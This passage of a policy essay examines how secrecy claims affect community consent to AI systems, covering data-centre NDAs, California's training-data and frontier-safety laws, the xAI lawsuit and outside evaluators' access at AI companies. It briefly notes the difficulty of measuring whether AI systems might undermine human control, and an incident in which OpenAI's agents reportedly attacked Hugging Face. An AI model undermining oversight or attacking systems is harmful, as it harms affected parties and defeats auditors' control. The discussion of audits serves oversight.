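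Cofone and Strandburg are more concerned with the motives behind secrecy claims. They describe a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the agent) acts on behalf of others (the principal) who can't easily check the work. They treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, including private firms in areas such as housing and employment, where the law gives them duties to the public. Such an organisation may spend too little on preventing errors that nobody notices and too much on preventing those that would make the news. It also decides what to disclose about its own work, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk of gaming and the value of its trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should take such fears at face value, though they don't claim that all of them are invented.

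A company that needs a village's vote has a motive to hide faults, whatever its duties to the public are. So the debatable question of whether a private company is really the public's agent doesn't matter much for consent.

Cofone and Strandburg's proposal starts with information that companies can disclose at little risk. Suppose the housing software wrongly rejects 3% of suitable tenants from one district and 12% from another. These two figures wouldn't let a rival copy the software or help an applicant cheat. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that an operator with a large gap like this has to disclose more, unless it can justify the gap. They would do the same if the errors fell mostly on one side, for instance if the software rejected many good tenants but almost never accepted a bad one. But an operator that never compared the districts would have no known gap to justify, so this proposal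 too would need a duty to test.

Margoni and King propose that whoever claims a trade secret should have to substantiate the claim before a public authority. The authority would decide, record its reasons so that others could review them, and keep disclosure as full as possible. This takes the decision away from the developer without requiring lawmakers to list every exception in advance. But an authority can only settle whether the company may legally withhold something. It might correctly find that the failed flood test is a trade secret, and the villagers' consent would still be invalid if they voted without knowing about the test.

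### When the community has the secret

Communities also keep secrets. A healer may keep secret which plant brings down a fever, and a clan may hold a ceremony at a place it never names to outsiders. Companies that train models on recordings and field notes may want this knowledge.

The members of the World Intellectual Property Organization have discussed protecting traditional knowledge for more than 25 years. Developed countries generally oppose protection for information they regard as already public. In *Secret Traditions as Trade Secrets* (2025), Bagley and Hughes, who both have experience negotiating treaties at the organization, suggest starting with the knowledge that isn't public. Almost every country accepts that some secret knowledge deserves protection against misappropriation, and Bagley and Hughes would extend this protection to what traditional communities keep private. A sacred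 song that is already widely known outside the community wouldn't qualify.

They think governments have overlooked the idea partly because people assume that trade-secret law covers only commercially valuable information. They argue that existing laws, read broadly, would cover much secret traditional knowledge, and that modest changes to international agreements could make this explicit. The fever remedy is the easier case because a drug company might pay for it. A ceremony may matter to a clan precisely because it isn't for sale, and it would be strange if the clan had to prove that the ceremony was worth money before it could stop a company from selling it.

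AI makes this protection more urgent and harder to enforce. Written Description says that someone who uses ChatGPT to find another person's trade secrets could be liable for misappropriating them. If courts accepted the healer's remedy as a trade secret, that might help her against a company that extracted it from a chatbot. But to prove that the chatbot had revealed her remedy, she would have to reveal it to the court. Like a developer defending a secret algorithm, she would need a trustworthy person who could examine the secret without disclosing it.

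The "secret or consent" argument applies to both the dam company and the villagers, but what each must disclose depends on who is asking for permission. The villagers can therefore demand the company's test results without explaining why they want no water released in the first week of June, though the company might call this a double standard. The villagers are setting a condition, not asking the company to accept a danger it can't see, and the company can work out what a week without releases would cost without knowing about the ceremony.

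The village can also be the one seeking consent. Suppose it offers to license its recordings to an AI company, knowing that some of the songs belong to a neighbouring clan that has refused permission. The village has to disclose the refusal, which is material because the company could face a claim from the clan, but it can still keep the meaning of the songs to itself.

A community may also have to reveal something for reasons unrelated to consent. If the villagers know that the bank near the ceremonial site is about to collapse, they should warn the company, but they can say where the bank is weak without saying why they go there. Keeping a place secret also makes it harder to protect, since the company can't program the system to keep a burial ground dry without knowing where it is. The villagers could ask the company to protect a kilometre of bank instead of the twenty metres that matter.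 This would limit the releases more than necessary, and the villagers would have to decide whether the secret was worth what both sides would lose.

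## How courts, governments and companies have settled disputes over secrecy

Communities have most often run into secrecy about AI when a developer has wanted to build a data centre nearby. Data centres hold the computers that train and run AI models. They need local land, electricity and water, so developers have to negotiate with local officials. Many of those officials first sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to reveal what the developer tells them.

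In 2025 the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner surveyed 31 data-centre projects in Virginia and found non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in at least 25, according to NEPM's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. (The Progressive, a US magazine, gives the same numbers but counts localities instead of projects.) In Louisiana, journalists used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. Those agreements cover several kinds of project, so the total doesn't show how often officials sign NDAs for data centres.

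Some of the Louisiana agreements concerned a 300-acre site in Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. Members of a state agency signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024, and members of a local development board signed in January 2026. The board approved the deal on 23 April at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents could not ask about water, power and the environment until a town hall in June, after the vote. Officials and company representatives told them that an outside study had found the environmental impact negligible, but that they wouldn't release it. The study may well be right, but residents have only the word of people who wanted the deal.

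### Why developers want NDAs

Developers usually approach a town while they are still comparing sites. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), an industry consultant explains that developers at this stage want to hide which properties they are considering, who might lease space, how they would finance the project and what the engineering plans show. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that his main reason for using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) is securities law. His company is publicly traded, so an official who hears about a possible new campus could break insider-trading rules without realising it. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs make officials better informed, because companies tell more to people who have signed one.

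Most of these reasons for secrecy apply only for a limited time. A developer no longer needs to hide its choice of site once it has chosen, and news of a new campus stops being inside information when the company announces it. Neither reason explains why the people of Boyce can't read an environmental study of a project that the state has already publicised.

NDAs also help developers bargain. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, says that controlling information gives developers an advantage when they shop among counties for the best deal. A developer may reasonably hide the most it would pay, but an NDA can also hide what officials are giving away, such as tax breaks and water, from the people who will have to do without the lost tax revenue and water.

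Boyce's residents would have trouble working out whom to blame for the secrecy. The director of the development board said that Applied Digital had required the NDAs. Cummins said he would love to get away from the agreements because they feel "sneaky to people". He also said his company generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public.

In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, a developer is building a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thinks they are unnecessary unless a company is going to share proprietary information. The parish posted its water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract on its website. The case shows that at least one very large project could go ahead with this much made public, though it can't show that every developer would accept such terms. Bourgeois says that without NDAs her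 agency's work "just doesn't happen".

### Two disputes about water

Google bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, for $14 million, and the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out how much water the data centre would use, saying that the figure was proprietary and that it had signed an NDA. The Rambler sued, and a judge repeatedly ruled in its favour. According to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements*, the authority then disclosed that the data centre would use between 2 and 8 million gallons a day.

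The authority's director said its earlier NDAs had ended when companies announced their projects, and that Google's was the first to stay in force after the announcement. A rival might learn something about a data centre's size or cooling from its exact water use, but could learn little from a range that wide.

In Wisconsin, Microsoft asked officials to treat records of its use of Lake Michigan water as trade secrets. The water was for a data centre in Mount Pleasant that will need more than 8 million gallons a year. Mount Pleasant has a water agreement with the nearby city of Racine, and an agreement among the Great Lakes states requires detailed records of any water that leaves the lakes' basin. An environmental group sued Racine for failing to hand over the records, and Microsoft's claim failed, The Progressive reports.

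Even at the bottom of its range, Google's project would use roughly 90 times the Racine figure. People in Botetourt County therefore couldn't have estimated the project's water use from Racine's, and general information about data centres' water use would not have helped much either.

In both disputes someone had to sue a public body that held the records. Promising a company secrecy generally doesn't exempt a US agency from public-records law, but many private companies aren't covered by such a law at all. Botetourt's residents still don't know how the data centre will get its electricity, because the local power company has signed an NDA too. The Rambler got the water figure only after the authority had approved the agreements, when the public could criticise the terms but no longer influence them before the vote.

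Sometimes a lawsuit would uncover nothing because officials never investigated. In 2021 California's energy commission published a 471-page environmental review of a Microsoft data centre in San Jose, with two paragraphs on water. The Progressive reports that the commission didn't investigate how much water the data centre would use or whether it would make droughts more likely, and left those questions to the local water utility. The utility would have been investigating its own customer. These effects were untested, in the sense used for the dam, so people in San Jose needed someone to investigate them more than they needed access to files.

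### Bans and pledges in 2026

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has banned NDAs on data-centre projects for the state agencies he oversees, and legislators have introduced bills against them in several states, including Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio. Shapiro's ban doesn't cover the townships and counties that decide most land-use questions, so a developer may still be able to ask a township for secrecy.

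Some companies have voluntarily pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March, after five Wisconsin communities had signed NDAs. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made the same pledge in the week of the November elections, but kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

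Saxena points out that the pledges cover agreements between the companies and public officials, but not always those that their partners or contractors sign. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency. A large data centre involves landowners, builders and utilities, so a company could keep its pledge while these other parties remain bound by confidentiality agreements.

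The pledges also don't commit anyone to publish anything. Without an NDA, an official who knows how much water a project will use can tell residents but may choose not to, and the company can avoid telling the official. Residents would learn more if officials had to post the documents, as West Feliciana does, especially if they had to post them before the vote.

### What California asks about training data

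Speakers of a small language may not know whether a company has trained a model on recordings of their elders. California has tried to make developers disclose more about their training data through a law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including those released since 2022.

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers at least twelve topics. They must name the sources or owners of the datasets, describe the type and approximate number of data points, and explain how the data serves the system's purpose. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, how they processed it, when it was collected and first used, and whether they used synthetic data. The law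 exempts some security, aviation and national-defence systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

The summaries can be very general. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary sorts its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The newsletter adds that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The speakers might therefore learn that a developer licensed audio archives without finding out whether those archives include their elders' voices.

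Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a transparency law on 29 December 2025, and published a limited summary of its own the next day. The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, thinks the case could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the United States.

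### When publishing a secret takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. According to Hattingh, xAI argues that AB 2013 breaks this rule in two ways. One is a "per se" taking, in which the government appropriates property outright or leaves its owner no use of it. Hattingh knows of no one who has won such a claim over trade secrets.

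xAI also claims a regulatory taking, in which the government keeps its hands off the property but restricts it too severely. Courts assess these claims by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about Grand Central Terminal, which the Penn Central railway company owned:

- how much economic damage the rule does to the owner
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose
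- whether the owner had a reasonable expectation, when it invested, that the government wouldn't do this

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the Supreme Court's main case on trade secrets as property. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on the product's effects on health and the environment. The company objected that the EPA could publish some of this research and use it to assess rivals' applications to sell similar products. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but whether the government had taken them depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted them.

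| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law promised | Could the EPA's use or disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No clear guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data and use it for rivals' applications on set terms | No |

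After 1978 Monsanto knew the conditions and could decide whether selling pesticides was worth accepting them. The Court regarded this as a voluntary exchange, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the Court didn't order the EPA to keep it secret, but Monsanto could ask for compensation.

A footnote in the decision addresses a situation close to the dam company's failed flood test. A company can lose money because publication helps its rivals, or because customers learn that the product is harmful. The Court said that only the first kind of loss can be the taking of a trade secret. If villagers read about the failed test and reject the dam system, the company loses a sale but no advantage over competitors.

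The ruling also suggests that a government should set its terms at the start. A town that announces then that it will publish water figures gives developers fair warning. If it signs an NDA instead, it makes a promise, as the EPA did between 1972 and 1978, that the developer can later claim to have relied on.

However, governments can't always require companies to give up trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell their products. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published cigarette makers' ingredient lists brand by brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a special benefit for which farmers had to give up part of their raisin crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards.

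Much therefore depends on whether an AI system is more like a pesticide or a box of raisins. The pesticide comparison is strong for software that opens a dam's gates and for the results of its safety tests, but weaker for a general chatbot and the sources of its training data. But California requires much less disclosure than Massachusetts did. Hattingh notes that xAI could say it filters its data without revealing how. California's weakest point is probably that its law reaches back to 2022, since a company can't decline a bargain over a system it has already released.

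### xAI in court

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general rather than itself. It hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

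A company with a real secret may be able to give a court such details without destroying the secret, because US courts can let parties file confidential information under seal. xAI could have asked to describe its methods to the judge this way, without telling its rivals.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. US courts are strictest with laws that force people to speak on matters other than commerce. They apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to most rules about commercial speech, under which the state must show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it helps people choose between AI products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but needed a likelihood to grant the injunction. He also doubted that "dataset" was too vague a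 word, since xAI had used it comfortably throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, while California answered that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company also said that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify compelled speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief on the other side, in which the institute argued that the public needs to know more about systems that are becoming part of its online life.

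The Ninth Circuit had recently decided a similar dispute about medicines. An Oregon law requires drug makers that sharply raise a price to report their costs, profits and reasons to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosing them. The two opinions in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, by Judges Koh and Bea (2025), both rejected the drug makers' general challenge to this public-interest exception as a taking of property. Bea reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained such an exception, so nobody could reasonably expect absolute secrecy there. The judges disagreed about free speech, because Bea thought the state couldn't make companies explain their pricing strategy.

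Koh, writing for the court, accepted that curiosity alone is generally not a good enough reason to compel disclosure. She considered fair bargaining a better reason, because drug buyers know far less than sellers. She compared the law to a San Francisco rule meant to protect tenants from accepting unfair buyout offers from landlords. Similar reasoning supports informing a community before it agrees to something, although the court was discussing what a state may require, not what makes an agreement valid.

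The Oregon case also shows that an exception may achieve little in practice. By December 2023 drug makers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, according to their trade association, and the agency has never published one of them. When a judge asked whether the lawsuit had influenced this, the state's lawyer said it was possible.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate laws. Companies must report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). The court blocked a requirement to report their financial risks from climate change, and found that requiring them to report emissions from their supply chains probably violates the First Amendment too.

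If judges treated AI the same way, a state could more easily make a developer report what its system has done than what the system might do to a village over twenty years. That would roughly match the distinction between withheld information and unpredictable effects. Untested effects would be harder to classify, because a law can make a company publish a result only after someone has produced it.

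*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the three judges who heard xAI's appeal on 18 November appeared sceptical of the company and mentioned the rulings on drug prices and climate. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The limit would be clearer under a rule that covered only the information buyers or affected communities need to make a decision.

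Popular AI reports that the court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. Developers must post their summaries in the meantime. A win for California would settle only whether the law stays in force during the lawsuit, since Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The Supreme Court could also change the rules for everyone. The drug makers have asked it to review the Oregon decision, and in June it invited the federal government to give its view, according to *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026). One question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets at all (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). A ruling that they can would help drug makers more directly than xAI, whose industry had few rules when it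 started.

### Rules that limit secrecy by subject

AB 2013 covers only training data, whether or not it is secret. Other laws take the same approach to decisions about individuals, pollution and chemical safety, and most have a longer record in court.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the court held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how different data about her would have changed the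 result.

The company said that this would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that in such cases the company must show the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer can see. Austria couldn't decide these cases in advance with a law that normally put trade secrets first. The ruling is close to what Margoni and King want for AI, because someone other than the developer judges the secrecy claim.

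The right belongs to the person whose data the company used. An applicant rejected by the council's housing software could use the right to find out which facts about her mattered, but not how often the software wrongly rejects people from her district. The town council couldn't use it before deciding whether to buy the software.

Environmental law does more for groups. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. It binds the EU and most European countries but not the United States. An authority may refuse in order to protect legitimate commercial secrets, but under the treaty, information on emissions relevant to protecting the environment "shall be disclosed". EU law firmly bars authorities from using commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions.

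The Court of Justice has read "emissions" broadly. In *Bayer CropScience* (2016), it included pesticides that farmers release in realistic use, and studies of the effects of those releases. People near a European data centre could therefore expect to see figures on the exhaust from its backup generators. The water the data centre takes in is environmental information but isn't obviously an emission, so a dispute like Botetourt County's would probably depend on how the authority weighed secrecy against the public interest. Most of what a community would ask about an AI model, such as its errors in a particular language, falls outside the treaty because it has nothing to do with the environment.

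Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies generally can't use confidentiality to stop the EPA from releasing health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. The EPA must still withhold details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of ingredients in a mixture. Since 2016, companies have also had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the protection usually expires after ten years unless they justify it again.

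The pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto* also has a way to inform the public without informing rivals. People who want a manufacturer's safety data must affirm that they aren't acting for a company that sells pesticides abroad. Someone could lie. Still, an AI developer that says it can't tell a village anything without telling its competitors should at least explain why a similar declaration wouldn't work.

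For decades, US chemical companies had to let the public see safety studies that they often had no duty to carry out. That combination rewards a developer for not investigating risks. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

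### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

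This at least tells readers that something is missing, which a community must know before it can consent to a secret. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove. The state may see the full text only if it investigates, whereas Oregon's drug agency receives the trade secrets at the start and decides whether to publish them. Readers of the published version might not be able to tell whether a redacted passage contains a method that only rivals would want or a failed test that would worry everyone.

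Hattingh expects SB 53 to survive constitutional challenges more easily than AB 2013, partly because it exempts trade secrets and partly because it addresses large-scale loss of life and damage. AB 2013 requires only shallow disclosure but has no trade secret exemption, while SB 53 demands more but has a wide exemption. xAI's lawsuit gives lawmakers elsewhere a reason to prefer SB 53's approach, even if the public learns less of what it most needs to know.

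### Information without a vote

| Rule | What an individual gets | What a regulator or court gets | What a community gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 2013 | A general summary of training data | A duty the state can enforce | The same summary |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation of a decision about her | The disputed secret, and the power to decide who sees it | Nothing as a group |
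| Aarhus Convention | Environmental information on request | Little power to hide emissions | A chance to comment before authorities permit certain projects |
| US chemicals law | Health and safety studies, if they exist | The full studies, and the power to order tests | The same studies |
| SB 53 | Frameworks and reports with redactions | Reports of serious incidents | The same redacted documents |

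None of these rules alone gives a community a right to refuse an AI system. The Aarhus Convention comes closest, because it requires authorities to take due account of public comments on some projects, but they can still approve a project that everyone in the area opposes. The power to refuse has to come from elsewhere, such as planning law, a town's control of its own purchasing, or an Indigenous people's right to free, prior and informed consent.

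American towns have sometimes used that power without having the information. At least 14 municipalities in Ohio have passed bans or restrictions on data centres, and in November 2026 voters in four states elected candidates who had promised to pause, limit or put conditions on them. Saxena reports that part of this opposition comes from the secrecy with which the projects were introduced. A developer that hides its water use to avoid a dispute may therefore provoke a ban that also applies to its more careful competitors.

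Residents of West Feliciana, by contrast, can read the whole contract for their data centre, including the tax incentives, and many still worry about water, power and noise. Publishing the contract online shows them what the parish agreed to on their behalf, but it doesn't give them a way to refuse.

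## What a community can demand under each barrier

Suppose the fishing village, unlike the people of West Feliciana, can refuse. The dam company then has a reason to meet the villagers' demands. The table pairs each question they sent to the company with a demand that fits it.

| What the villagers ask | Barrier | What they can demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which years of river records did the company use as training data? | Withheld | A published list |
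| How did the system do in the company's flood tests? | Withheld | Published failure rates, and the full results for the village's expert |
| What has gone wrong on another river? | Withheld | The incident log without names, and the original for the expert |
| Who can overrule the system at night? | Withheld | A published rota and telephone number |
| How will it behave in a long drought? | Untested | A simulation of dry years that the village chooses |
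| Will hourly changes in flow strand young fish? | Untested | Trial releases, with fish counts here and on a similar stretch of river |
| What will the next update change? | Undecided | A promise to install nothing before repeating the flood tests |
| Will electricity prices ever influence the releases? | Undecided | A promise that they won't, with logs to check it |
| How will it interact with pumps and power trading? | Partly untested, partly unpredictable | A joint simulation now, and another whenever a new system connects |
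| On which night will it first misjudge a flood? | Unpredictable | Sirens, a human operator and a compensation fund |
| How will it change fishing customs over twenty years? | Unpredictable | Regular reviews with the fishers, and an expiry date |

The wrong demand can waste the village's bargaining power. If the company already has the flood results, an offer to monitor the river would only delay information the company could release today. A demand for the company's files on what fishing customs will be like in twenty years would gain nothing, because no such files exist.

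### Release, tests and promises

Some withheld information would carry little risk if released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what a company should show its own auditors, and treats information about the company's structure as the clearest case for unrestricted access. Auditors need it to plan properly, and sharing it risks only modest embarrassment. Access to model weights is riskier because a leak could lead to misuse. By that reasoning, the company has little excuse for hiding who is on duty at night, but a better one for keeping the weights on its own computers.

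The villagers' expert should ask for working papers as well as finished reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, through secure channels and with legal safeguards. A polished safety report could easily omit a technician's complaint about the icy river gauge, but meeting notes might include it.

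Before an effect is tested, the community and the company should agree on what result would count as failure. Otherwise the company can call any result acceptable once it has seen it. They should also agree to publish the result whatever it is. The fish count should be compared with one from a stretch of river that the trial releases don't reach, since young fish may be scarce that spring for some other reason.

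A promise about an undecided matter has to be specific enough for someone to check. If the company promises to ignore electricity prices, an inspector can compare the release logs with the prices. A match wouldn't prove the company broke its promise, because cold weather might affect both, but it would justify a closer look. The promise also has to bind anyone who buys the company. If a supplier can update the model remotely, the company needs the supplier's agreement before it can promise the village anything about updates.

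### When the expert knows but may not tell

Suppose the company lets the village's hydrologist read everything, provided she keeps its secrets. She comes back and says, "Vote yes."

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who can't read his scan can still learn from his surgeon how likely he is to die in the operation, and decide whether to take that risk. But if the hydrologist is allowed to say only that the dam system is "acceptably safe", she has already weighed the danger against the benefits, and she doesn't face that danger herself. The villagers may knowingly leave the decision to her. If they didn't mean to, she has decided for them without their informed consent.

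The confidentiality agreement should therefore cover her evidence, such as the simulation code, but not the material facts. She should be free to tell the villagers that the system opens the gates too late in two floods out of a hundred, mostly during snowmelt, and that a late opening could drown someone on the lower bank. The villagers then have the information they need to decide, although they have to trust her that it is true.

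That trust is easier to justify when experts agree on how to establish a fact. Two hydrologists who measure the same river will usually get similar figures. Research on whether people could lose control of AI is much less settled. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good benchmark results may mean only that training taught a model to do well on benchmarks. She argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. A community whose question depends on such judgment needs to see more of the evidence, or to hear from several experts who may disagree.

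Experts have already had to report on AI without telling all they knew. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

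METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the evidence hidden from readers also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations who could see it remained very uncertain about what it meant.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Making the work harder to check for those reasons may be reasonable when the aim is to inform the public about the pace of AI research, but it would be a poor trade for a village that has to decide whether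 to accept a danger to its own members.

If the company insists on confidentiality, the villagers can ask for these conditions:

- The village chooses the expert, and the company pays her through a fund that the village controls.
- She decides which files to read and which employees to interview.
- She may report her conclusions and all material facts without the company's approval.
- She may say what the company refused to show her or made her leave out, and which conclusions depend on it.
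- She may advise the village to refuse, even if she can't explain why.
- She may warn people of a danger to life immediately.

An expert who tells the villagers to vote no but can't tell them why is giving frustrating advice, but they can act on it. They can also ask a second expert to read the same files.

The company should still have a chance to correct the hydrologist's mistakes. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in India's Financial Express, distinguishes correcting facts from editorial control. Where publication could cause harm, it would let an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public record would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. This would suit the village well, because the company would no longer decide what to redact and the hydrologist would not have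 to judge every security risk herself.

Experts can also hold back without being ordered to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but an expert who needs companies' cooperation for her next inspection has a reason to be tactful. The villagers should therefore ask whether their hydrologist hopes to work for the dam industry again.

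### What AI companies let outside evaluators see

Evaluators and AI companies spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating over similar conditions. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said the companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

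The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. A village could reasonably accept the bar on simultaneous work for its hydrologist. It should resist having employees watch the interviews, because an engineer may not admit to a fault while a manager is listening.

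By mid-October Anthropic was developing three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, but with redactions they can publicly challenge |
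| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as at the second level |

Six METR employees have access at the third level, with office space and company hardware, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, started at the first level and may later get more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

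OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it will share source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises the arrangement in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), partly because OpenAI chooses which employees one evaluator, Apollo Research, can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

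Lack of time can limit an inspection as much as lack of access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at its offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Mother Jones reports that the volume of material led them to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A hydrologist with full access to ten years of logs but only two days to read them would have a similar problem.

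A reviewer given confidential access can still publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR still published its view that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The main difference from the village's conditions is who chooses the expert. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which worries some experts. A village can ask to choose the expert because the company wants something from it, a bargaining position the general public lacks.

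### How much access an inspection needs

The village may not need access to a model's internals for every question. Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's results depend on her access to the model, the number of queries she can send it, and the size of the auditing program she can run. They trained small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors and varied all three resources together.

One task was to estimate the average difference in how a model treats two groups. The auditing networks examined 1,650 small models, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to the models' internal workings. If this also holds for the council's housing software, an inspector comparing two districts should insist on submitting many test applications before she argues about seeing the code.

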